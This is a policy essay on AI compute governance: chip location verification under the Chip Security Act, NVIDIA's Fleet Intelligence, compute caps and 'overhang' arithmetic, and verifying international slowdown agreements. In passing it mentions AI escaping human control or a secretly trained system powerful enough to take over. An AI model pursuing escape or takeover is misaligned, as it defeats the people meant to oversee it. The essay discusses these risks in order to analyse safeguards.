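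The original version, the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The department would then have had to study additional mechanisms, including ways to verify workloads and to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, and require any it judged appropriate. The mechanisms could serve any national-security or foreign-policy objective the department considered appropriate, so the bill itself would have allowed the kind of expansion that critics fear.

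In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a narrower version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It drops the workload checks, the modification of illegal chips and the reference to any foreign-policy objective. It gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule, which exporters could satisfy with site audits or inventory checks as well as signals from the chips. Exporters would also have reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before reporting it.

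The kill-switch clause in the June text of the act doesn't forbid the department to require kill switches, although supporters say the act rules them out. Under the clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). The same list leaves the department's other export-control powers intact.

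The department could also require stronger mechanisms after a further review, which would cover ways to prevent unauthorised use. A court might well decide that Congress named kill switches because it did not want them, but the text leaves this open to argument. A short clause forbidding the department to require a kill switch under the act would remove most of the doubt.

Besides helping to locate chips, the act would let the department keep a record of every exported AI chip, including its current user, and demand information from anyone who designs, sells or guards the chips. Companies might benefit in return, because the department would have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms.

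Researchers probably had some influence on the bill. Its June text lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" among the permitted methods, which is close to how Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explained the idea to Transformer. This technical term is better evidence of influence than anything that links the field to the 2022 export controls. But smuggling gave Congress a separate reason to act, and without the researchers Congress might have settled for more inspections.

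Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose a stricter bill next year, according to Infobae. It would require anyone operating an advanced processor to have a licence, which the processor would verify before connecting. That would move American policy from reporting to blocking unlicensed use.

Foster's plan supports the view that location tracking leads to stronger controls, but he has announced it openly and would need new legislation. That legislation may not pass, since Congress has so far weakened the original act.

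### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory for some customers

NVIDIA has moved faster than Congress, introducing its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. Customers chose whether to install it, and the program on their servers was open source. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs expected it to do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

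In early November 2026, however, NVIDIA reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require the service for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds". CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service will let the Commerce Department audit which chips these companies have and where the chips are. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was due to face questions in Congress the same week.

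Within a year, NVIDIA turned a tool that customers could refuse into one that some of them need to do business with the company. It did this by changing its terms, under political pressure over a scandal, and didn't need a new law, a chip redesign or an off-switch. In August 2025, Reber had defended phone-finding functions on the grounds that users control them. That defence no longer applies to Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, although the company's denial of kill switches still holds, since the service can't disable a chip.

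Besides locations, the service records power use, processor activity, memory traffic and the performance of connections between chips, according to Jacobs. Ansari reports that classifiers use almost the same signals to recognise AI training. Someone with access to the full data could therefore try to work out what a foreign customer was doing without changing the chips or the monitoring program. There is no evidence that NVIDIA or the Commerce Department does this, and the announced audits concern identity and location, but only contracts and company policy seem to prevent it.

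The requirement may prove modest in practice. NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small number compared with the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that smugglers are thought to have taken to China. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has given no timetable for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce its checks or punish customers who don't comply.

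In March 2026, NVIDIA's industry association called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. If he is right, the technical obstacle was never large, and research on location verification may have mattered less than NVIDIA's willingness to use it.

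### Use of chip controls against a state's own people

A government could also use chip-level controls at home. If it held the only licensing key for every data-centre chip in the country, it could refuse licences to a newspaper, an opposition party's technology supplier or a company whose owner had criticised the president. If the chips also reported their workloads, it could see which universities were training models and perhaps what for. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

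Police states wouldn't gain much from chip-level controls at first. A government that controls the police and the courts can already send officers to a data centre, cut off its electricity or order a cloud company to close an account, so it doesn't need a cryptographic key to stop a large AI cluster. Such clusters are also few and hard to hide.

The danger of a government using chip licences to shut down computers is greater in a country where judges and officials can still refuse its demands. To seize a data centre, a government needs people to carry out the order, and journalists may notice. One official may be enough to withhold a licence, which can then expire without publicity. The owner then has to go to court to get the computers working again, whereas without licensing the government would have to go to court to shut them down.

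Control over chips would also matter more if AI systems did much of the work of soldiers, analysts and civil servants. A leader who could switch those systems on or off would depend less on human cooperation. But chip controls could also stop a small group from secretly training a system powerful enough to take over, so whether they make seizing power easier or harder can depend on who operates them.

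The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act creates little domestic risk of this kind, because it applies to exported chips and doesn't direct the Commerce Department to cover any in the United States. Foster's licensing idea could create more. If Congress applied it to every advanced processor, American companies would need permission too, and the design of the key system would affect civil liberties as well as trade. Other governments could also copy the published designs. China, for example, could put licence checks in Huawei's chips and set the rules for their use.

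### How well the safeguards would hold

The simplest safeguard is to collect only location data. A server can check a chip's location by timing its signed reply, without any data about the user's work, and a change in policy alone can't shut down a chip that has no refusal function. This protection is strong when the limit is built into the technology, but much weaker when the system collects other data and its operator only promises not to share them, as with Fleet Intelligence.

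Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security designs for flexHEG's guarantee processor, so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. This could address part of Beijing's complaint about the H20. But buyers would also need to check that the factory had followed the published design, which is hard when a chip has billions of transistors. Publishing the design also wouldn't stop a government from openly adding an off-switch.

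Another option is to require several parties' consent, so that no government can act alone. Whether this protects the user depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* keyholders, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. For example, if a licence needs three of five signatures, no party can issue it alone, and blocking it takes three refusals. If it needs all five, any one party can block it.

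A strict consent rule for running chips makes them easier to turn off. That would suit a rare and dangerous training run but would be bad for a hospital's ordinary computing. For ordinary use, designers could let chips run by default and require several signatures on any order to stop them. This would protect users better, though an owner who kept the chips offline might never receive the order.

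The key holders also have to be independent of one another. If they are all agencies of the same government, one election can replace the people in charge of every key. Keys held by several countries, or by courts and independent auditors, would be harder for a new president to gain control of. Even then, a law could require the chip maker to put different keys in the next generation of chips.

American AI policy gives little reason to trust legal limits alone. President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting rule within days of taking office, and the government repeatedly reversed its chip export decisions. The next change may bring tighter controls. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become House speaker in January, told reporters he strongly supports the chip provisions in the Senate's defence bill. A majority that wanted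 kill switches could repeal the clause about them through ordinary legislation.

Hardware changes more slowly than law, so if today's chips have a built-in mechanism for blocking workloads, every later government gets it, including governments its designers would never have trusted with it. Without that mechanism, a new government that wanted one would have to rely on firmware updates or wait years for new chips to replace the old ones.

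## Whether capping training compute stores up a later jump

A government that could count chips and check their use could also cap training compute, the amount of computation used in any one training run. No government appears to have done this yet, but researchers have proposed several versions. Critics reply that a cap would only delay progress, because the supply of chips would keep growing and developers could train much larger models almost as soon as the cap ended.

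A sudden jump would leave people less time to notice and fix problems. The danger depends on what builds up during the cap, how the cap ends, and how quickly developers can use what has built up.

### What "overhang" means

Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an "overhang", but they use the word for several different things. *Cruxes for overhang*, an article from the research group AI Impacts, uses the meaning that matters for a cap, which is how far leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules let them, mainly by using more training compute. For example, a developer that has the chips for 10<sup>28</sup> operations but is allowed to use only 10<sup>26</sup> has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

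"Overhang" can also mean hardware that could do more with better methods, rather than with a change in the rules. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no such overhang today, because researchers have made each breakthrough about as early as the available chips allowed. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the chip factories, digital text and computerised office work that already existed when ChatGPT appeared.

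A reader's comment under the AI Impacts article describes another kind of overhang, the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so its training cluster could have run more than a thousand copies. A cap on training doesn't close this gap, and if the number of chips grows during the cap, developers can run more copies of the models they already have.

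### The argument in steps

The case against a cap has five premises:

1. The cap stops developers from training larger models.
2. Meanwhile, chips become better and more plentiful, and researchers find better methods.
3. The cap ends, or developers find a way round it.
4. Developers quickly use everything that has built up.
5. Fast progress is more dangerous than the same progress at a steady pace.

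If all five are true, a cap makes the period after it more dangerous. To show that the cap does harm overall, critics also have to show that this extra danger outweighs the benefit of the time gained.

### A three-year example

If a government caps training runs at today's size for three years while the compute available for one run grows *g*-fold each year, the first run after the cap can be *g*³ times as large as the cap allowed. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI.

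| Compute during the cap | Growth per year | Possible jump after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as the largest training runs have | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| Grows as fast as OpenAI's total did in 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| Grows as fast as the world's total did in 2025 | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Budget for each run stays flat while chips improve | 1.35-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Chip stock is frozen | None | None |

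The 125-fold figure is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that developers have also been training for longer, which multiplied the compute per run by about 1.4 each year. Developers can't store up training time, and excluding its contribution lowers growth to about 3.6-fold a year, or 46-fold over three years.

Better chips alone would produce a much smaller jump. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause but only 2.3-fold in three years. A large jump after a short cap therefore requires people to keep buying many more chips while the cap is in force.

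Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the central rate, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much compute after three years.

Under a cap on run size, developers use these algorithmic improvements as they arrive. After three years, a run of the permitted size would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have at the start. If available compute had also grown fourfold a year, only the 64-fold increase in hardware would remain unused.

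If research continued, a ban on new frontier systems would store up a much larger jump than a cap on training compute would. Nobody could use the better methods or the extra chips until the ban ended, when developers would gain both at once and their effective compute would rise 1,728-fold (27 × 64). The total increase would be the same under a cap, but it would not all come at once.

By the same arithmetic, a fixed cap would not stop capability from rising. To do that, a regulator would have to cut the permitted run size each year to a third of the previous year's, which would store up as large a later jump as a ban. Limits on compute also do little to stop algorithmic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that even a cap at the compute used for GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogues.

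These figures measure compute rather than capability. Belrose points out that the returns to extra compute diminish fairly sharply, so a training run 64 times larger doesn't produce a model 64 times as capable.

### Why the harm must come from speed

In the example, a developer with no cap would also have had a 1,728-fold increase by the end of the third year. A jump can therefore bring progress back to where it would have been without the cap, but no further, and AI is less capable until the jump happens. Any harm from the cap must come from how fast progress catches up.

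Developers might catch up completely when a pause ends, or progress might resume at its old rate, so that a three-year pause delays progress by three years. AI Impacts expects something between these extremes, partly because progress in AI speeds up further progress. Better models help researchers, earn money for more chips and attract talent, and a cap weakens all of these effects.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives one intermediate answer, based on an economic model of a laboratory. The model runs from the point where AI can automate the software engineering behind AI research to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute quadruples every year and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year even before counting the help from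 better models.

Suppose the laboratory stops all capability research for *p* months at the start and then resumes with its usual share of compute. In Gan's equations, the remaining time *T*, in months, satisfies

2<sup>*p*/12</sup> × (2<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1) = 2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1.

The right-hand side is the amount of research needed, and the first term on the left is how much faster the laboratory works after the pause. A one-year pause shortens the 18 months to about 11, so it delays the finish by 5 months rather than 12. A three-year pause shortens the 18 months to about 3.6 and delays the finish by almost 22 months.

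In this model the laboratory never fully catches up, but after a three-year pause it goes through the most dangerous period five times as fast. That result depends on AI doing much of the research. If a cap ended before AI could do that, people would have to do more of the work and the jump would be slower.

A cap can also make a race more dangerous without any jump. AI Impacts notes that a cap erodes the leading laboratories' advantage, because rivals can reach the limit while the leaders wait there. In the race model described earlier, with an enmity of 0.4, shrinking the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.125. Several developers could therefore be level when the cap ends, each with little room for caution.

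### Whether chips would keep accumulating

A cap might slow the growth of the chip stock. Developers who couldn't train larger models would have less reason to order chips, and chip makers would have less reason to build factories. Investors and students might also move to other fields. If so, a long cap would store up a much smaller jump than one would expect from current growth rates.

This argument was stronger when developers bought chips mainly to train new models. Demand for running models is now large enough to keep chip factories busy for some time. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a shortage caused by AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips were falling but have begun to rise sharply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together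 had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A cap on training would leave most of that demand in place, at least at first. But existing models would eventually run out of new customers, and chip sales would probably grow more slowly without better models. For a three-year cap, the jump would most likely fall between the table's 2.5-fold and 27-fold rows, though one developer could exceed that range by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

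The same demand makes it harder to redirect the accumulated compute to a huge training run, because a developer would lose revenue by taking chips away from serving customers. Many developers would probably accept that loss for a few months if they expected the new model to earn much more.

### How quickly developers could scale up

New compute takes longer to obtain as the amount grows. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and using its results:

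- Renting up to $30 million of chips takes almost no time.
- Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year.
- A new $3 billion data centre takes one to two years.
- A very large data centre or power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years.
- A new cutting-edge chip factory, needed for investments of about $300 billion, takes four to five years.

There are exceptions, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which had more than 100,000 chips and took 122 days to build. But the estimates explain why developers can't normally multiply their compute a hundredfold whenever they want. A cap removes part of this obstacle, because chips installed while it is in force will already have buildings and power when it ends.

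Those chips might still not be set up for one very large training run, which is easiest on a single cluster with fast connections. Developers can serve customers from many separate data centres, so under a cap they would have little reason to build such clusters unless they expected the cap to end soon. Better methods for training across several sites would make a single cluster less necessary.

Training also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that runs become uneconomic beyond roughly nine months, because a developer that started later, with better chips and methods, could overtake them. Experience also matters. AI Impacts expects a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations to go better for a developer that did one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. A developer that skips the smaller run is more likely to waste its compute.

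Progress seems unlikely to return to its old path as quickly as some critics fear. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett warns that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" when a pause ends. With people still directing the research, catching up after a three-year cap seems more likely to take a year or two. Progress would still be faster than normal during that time, but developers would probably train several models along the way, which researchers could test.

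### How a cap would end

An overhang does no harm as long as the cap lasts and developers can't evade it. Governments often replace temporary bans with permanent rules instead of dropping them. In 1974, for example, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, strict guidelines replaced the halt but still ruled out some experiments. Regulators later relaxed some of the guidelines. If an AI cap ended this way, developers would have little chance to scale up suddenly.

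American AI policy has been less stable, with reversals on reporting rules and chip exports. AI Impacts says a cap could end abruptly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it. A government might repeal a cap after a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success convinces leaders that they are falling behind.

A repeal of this kind would be especially dangerous, because developers would scale up in a hurry and governments would be reluctant to restrain them. Growing compute also makes such a repeal more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind a leader whose AI development has stopped. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed. A government that discovered a rival's secret project late in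 a pause would therefore have less time to respond and more reason to abandon the cap at once.

### Whether fast progress is more dangerous

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals comes from sudden jumps in capability. Researchers make AI safer by testing systems and correcting the faults they find. If the next system is only slightly more capable, they can use older, well-tested systems to help check it. After a sudden jump, they might get only one chance to make the new system safe.

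Belrose also expects safety research to stagnate during a pause, because researchers could test their ideas only on older models. As evidence, Belrose cites the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and relied on theory that has aged badly.

That comparison is weaker now because researchers who paused today would have far more capable models than anyone had before 2020, and could spend years learning how they work. Gan reports that Amodei argues current models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago.

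Gan's model clarifies the disagreement by dividing the danger into two parts. One part builds up with every month that people use a model of a given capability, and the other depends on how far capability advances. If a laboratory makes the same advance twice as fast, the second danger is twice as high each month but lasts half as long, so its total stays the same. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

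In this model, speed alone doesn't add danger. It would if danger rose more than in proportion to speed, for instance because regulators and companies could cope with one new problem at a time but not with five. Speed would also add danger if safety research were much more productive on the newest models.

The three-year pause would extend the time safety researchers have before AI surpasses human experts from 18 months to almost 40, but capability would be advancing for only 3.6 months of that time. The pause would more than double what they learn if research is equally useful whenever it happens, but reduce it by 80% if research is useful only while capability is advancing.

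Some faults appear only in more capable models, but methods for inspecting or controlling today's models are likely to help with later ones. Several years of extra research would therefore probably be worth a moderate jump, but not necessarily one so fast that researchers had only weeks to study each new model.

### Evidence from other technologies and from the 2026 pauses

Historical cases are of little help here. A good comparison would be a technology held back by an outside event while one of its main inputs kept improving, and AI Impacts doubts that any great example exists.

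The land speed record comes closest to an example of a delayed jump. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, largely because the Second World War had diverted industry. Substantial progress resumed only in 1963, when a car broke the record using a jet engine, a technology engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. Speeds rose quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the earlier trend, and then progress stopped again.

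Record-breaking cars are also a tiny market, so engine makers didn't depend on them. AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a halt to AI would affect chip makers much more.

The navies of the 1920s and 1930s are a more disputed example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the building of large warships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty system ended in 1936, the United States built a large fleet. The country entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and added more than twenty by 1945. Some people think the treaty stored up this jump.

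But the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan even without a treaty. The data are also poor. Figures for total tonnage combine warships with support vessels and active ships with reserve ships, and some may be wrong by a factor of ten. They also show no clear jump for most other great powers. The treaties are better evidence that countries look for ways around a limit. Italy misreported the weight of its ships, for example, and Japan eventually left the treaty system.

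Nuclear power also doesn't fit the theory well. Reactors became cheaper during the 1960s, then much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Supporters of deregulation hope costs could return to 1960s levels, but they don't expect reactors to become as cheap as they would be if the early trend had continued for decades.

AI could still differ from the historical cases. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggests that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban. If AI depends mainly on compute, a ban on frontier AI won't stop its most important input from getting cheaper. The historical cases are therefore evidence that a jump isn't the normal result of a pause, but they can't rule one out for AI.

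AI companies also interrupted some of their own training in 2026. OpenAI, for example, announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. This is weak evidence about overhangs because the pause was short. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year adds only about 5% in two weeks, far too little to produce a visible jump.

The company could also continue its other work, and its competitors had no obligation to stop. The company chose to pause, so the episode is weak evidence of how developers would behave once a legal limit they had resented for years was lifted. A useful test would have to cover most leading developers and last at least a year.

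### Designs that would shrink the jump

Most published proposals begin with a fixed limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a pause on training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The total includes computation used to fine-tune a model, or to train a larger model that a smaller one learns from, so developers can't avoid the limit by splitting up the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical threshold.

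A cap that rises each year would store up a smaller later jump. If available compute grows *g*-fold a year and the cap rises *r*-fold, the gap between them after *n* years is (*g*/*r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If available compute grows fourfold a year, a fixed cap leaves a 64-fold gap after three years, while a cap that doubles each year leaves an 8-fold gap. But the rising cap also lets developers train models with eight times as much compute by then, not counting gains from better methods.

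A government could also start with a fixed cap and raise it gradually. Suppose available compute has reached 64 times the cap and continues to grow fourfold a year. If the cap then rises eightfold a year, the gap halves each year and closes in six years. Belrose objects that this only partly solves the problem, because the compute developers may use still grows faster than it would have without a pause. In this example it grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold, which is a drawback, but a much smaller one than a sudden 64-fold jump.

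Another option is to release the extra compute in stages, depending on the results of safety tests. A regulator might let developers quadruple the size of their training runs, then spend six months testing the new models before deciding whether to allow the next step. Three steps would close a 64-fold gap in about 18 months. AI Impacts likewise prefers safety tests or a gradually rising limit to a cap that expires all at once.

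*Taking control* (2023) proposes letting companies train models above a "danger threshold" only if they convince regulators that the risk is acceptably low. Above a second, higher threshold, only an international organisation could develop AI. That organisation's models might keep advancing while companies were capped, so lifting the cap would cause a smaller jump in the most advanced AI, but many more developers would suddenly be able to build it.

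Regulators could also limit how fast a laboratory advances after a pause. Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original schedule, because its total compute has quadrupled. It could use the rest for safety research or serving customers. An inspector would then have to check how the laboratory divided its compute, which is harder than checking the size of a training run.

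All these designs work best if governments end the cap in an orderly way. A government that abandons a cap because it fears a rival could abandon the stages and speed limits on the same day. Limits on chip production would hold up better, because factories take years to build even after the limits are repealed, and if the chip stock is frozen, there is no extra hardware to release.

Production limits would be harder to adopt, though. Belrose notes that many industries and ordinary consumers use graphics chips. A government could exempt most of these users, since data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of all chips, but hospitals and businesses that run AI would still face shortages. Countries that refused to take part could also build their own chip factories.

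A less drastic option is to let people build chips that are good at running models but bad at training them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such inference-only hardware among possible measures. Customers could keep using AI while little of the new compute was available for training. But older chips could still train models, and the new ones would let developers run more copies of existing systems.

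Limits on research would reduce the stock of unused methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers restricting research into more capable general-purpose AI and into training across scattered chips, alongside a cap on the size of training runs. But *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if powerful AI is near, pausing software progress while the number of chips keeps growing can make the eventual takeoff faster, because more chips will be available to run AI researchers when it begins.

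The most dangerous combination is therefore a complete ban on new systems, unlimited chip production and no plan for ending the ban. A government might choose this after a frightening accident, because a ban alone is the simplest rule to announce. Compute governance researchers can reduce this danger by designing better caps in advance, but their work also makes it easier for a government to adopt any cap.

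### Whether export controls create an overhang

A cap leaves developers with chips that they could suddenly switch to large training runs if it were lifted, whereas export controls keep Chinese developers from having the chips at all. AI Impacts similarly says that policies that raise the cost of compute clearly don't create an overhang.

If Washington lifted the controls, Chinese companies would have to order chips, compete with American buyers for limited supplies and find space in data centres. They could begin within months, but building large new data centres would usually take a year or more.

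Rented chips are a partial exception. ChinaTalk estimates that overseas rentals provide about a third of China's compute for training the most advanced models. If the November 2026 rule stopped all these rentals and Washington later repealed it, the rentals could resume quickly and raise China's training compute by half. But the owners would probably have rented the chips to someone else in the meantime.

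Better methods could make the later jump larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Chinese developers already use their improvements as they find them, so those gains aren't stored up. But a company that had learned to work with few chips could make unusually good use of a larger supply.

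Suddenly ending the controls would therefore probably narrow America's lead much more than it would advance the world's most capable AI. The danger would come from closer competition, as the race model predicts, rather than from a store of unused chips.

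## How compute governance can make a slowdown possible

Two governments may both want to slow AI development and still continue at full speed, because neither can see whether the other has slowed down. Research on counting and checking chips could solve part of this problem by giving each side a way to verify that the other is keeping to an agreed limit. No governments appear to have tried this yet, so the benefit is still hypothetical.

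### When an agreement would hold

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. When one side catches the other cheating, it starts racing too.

The model gives each side a value of 1 if both keep the agreement. Winning the race safely is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If *p* is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the probability that the side that cheats first would win a race that doesn't, then cheating is worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q* on average. Keeping the agreement is better as long as

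*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

Verification works by lowering *q*. A side that can cheat for a year before anyone notices builds a large lead, but if inspectors catch it within days, it has little more than an even chance of winning. The table uses Aarne and Petrie's example values, *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 10%, and compares slow detection (*q* = 90%) with fast detection (*q* = 60%).

| What the two sides do | Slow detection | Fast detection |
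|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 1.22 for the racer, 0.14 for the other | 0.81 for the racer, 0.54 for the other |
| Both race from the start | 0.68 each | 0.68 each |

With slow detection, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get a payoff of 0.68, although both would prefer 1. With fast detection, a side that expects its rival to slow down does best by slowing down too.

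Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, because its payoff is 0.68, compared with 0.54 for slowing down. Verification can sustain an agreement, but it can't make two governments sign one if each suspects the other will race.

It also can't restrain a government that values winning highly enough. Even if inspectors caught every violation at once, the two sides would then race on equal terms, and the cheater would have a 50% chance of winning. A government that valued winning at 4 would get 1.8 from cheating, compared with 1 from the agreement. It would comply only if it thought a race had more than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

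Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that the agreement is stable, however slow the detection, if the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*. They mistakenly give the threshold as 1/*W*. For *W* = 4, the risk would have to exceed 75%, not 25%, so very ambitious governments are much harder to hold to an agreement than the paper implies. For *W* = 1.5, the threshold falls from 67% to 33%, which makes an agreement easier to sustain than the paper implies.

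They acknowledge another weakness, which is that most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, and *q* is 70%, cheating is worth 1.03 instead of 0.95, which is enough to break the agreement.

A country that is already far ahead may not want to join the agreement. With an 80% chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing would be 1.08. It might still sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

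### What inspectors would check

An agreement would need a starting count of the chips each side has. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by a permanent register and random visits:

- At a data centre, inspectors would check that the registered chips were still there, that nobody had tampered with them, and that the building held no undeclared AI cluster.
- At a chip factory, they would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips.
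- They would also check that important chipmaking machines were still in the factories where their owners had registered them.

Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating. If a state has altered *n* registered chips and inspectors examine a random fraction *f* of all registered chips, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Examining one chip in a thousand gives a 63% chance when the state has altered 1,000 chips, and more than 99.99% when it has altered 10,000. Catching the cheating also requires inspectors to recognise an altered chip when they examine it.

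The formula does not cover chips that were never registered. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data centre. They expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings in satellite pictures and for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. A government could also move some chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit.

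Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them, because the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Steady power use is one clue that a data centre is training a model. Ansari reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, a steady draw of about 150 kilowatts, and the largest training runs now use far more. But climate simulations also draw steady power, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based check would raise a false alarm.

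Governments don't have these abilities even at home. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### Punishing violations or preventing them

Inspectors can only report a violation, so an agreement based on verification alone depends on the threat of retaliation. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop complying too, and both would be back in the race. The alternative is to build the limits into the chips. Chips with a flexHEG guarantee processor would refuse jobs forbidden by what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset, which nobody could change without the signatures of all or most of the participating states.

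A ruleset makes it harder for one government to leave an agreement suddenly. With verification alone, both sides keep many unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, AI capability could make the kind of dangerous jump that critics of compute caps fear. Under a ruleset, a state with its own chip factories could still leave by making unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to react.

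A ruleset could fail more seriously if one state found a flaw that let it unlock its own chips. Its rivals would remain bound by the rules, and that state could refuse to sign the update they needed to unlock theirs. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make rulesets unacceptable to major powers. They also admit that a chip alone may never be able to identify dangerous computations, since the danger often depends on how someone uses the result.

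*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", relies more heavily on prevention. It combines eleven mechanisms, including chips that stop at a fixed number of operations, a global chip registry, identity checks on buyers and limits on chip production. The paper claims that credible mechanisms already exist, but says it doesn't assume that the political will, institutions or mature technology are in place. One of the eleven is export controls, which can keep chips from countries outside an agreement but can't be the basis of an agreement between the country that imposes them and the country they target.

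### Preparing a halt before anyone agrees to one

Barnett and Scher want governments to separate the ability to stop dangerous AI work from the decision to stop it. They call the ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements for restricting such work everywhere. They call a worldwide moratorium a "Halt", and think it might have to last for decades. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want the Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

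This separation suits governments that aren't ready to slow down, since they could begin a chip census without promising to stop anything. But the Off Switch is still mostly a list of questions for later research, such as which chips governments would need to monitor during a Halt and how they could do it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the plan is hard to carry out, delays the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy. They also see a moderate risk that the world would get stuck with bad institutions, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

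Knowing about a rival's chips could slow AI development in a more dangerous way. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This deterrence works only if each side can see the other's projects. A register of data centres would help both inspectors and anyone choosing targets for sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in that world and low under a Halt.

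### How long the tools would take and what they would cost

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms in April 2026, and the ones a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip, were among the least mature. He estimated that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take about four more years to spread, so work that began that month would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

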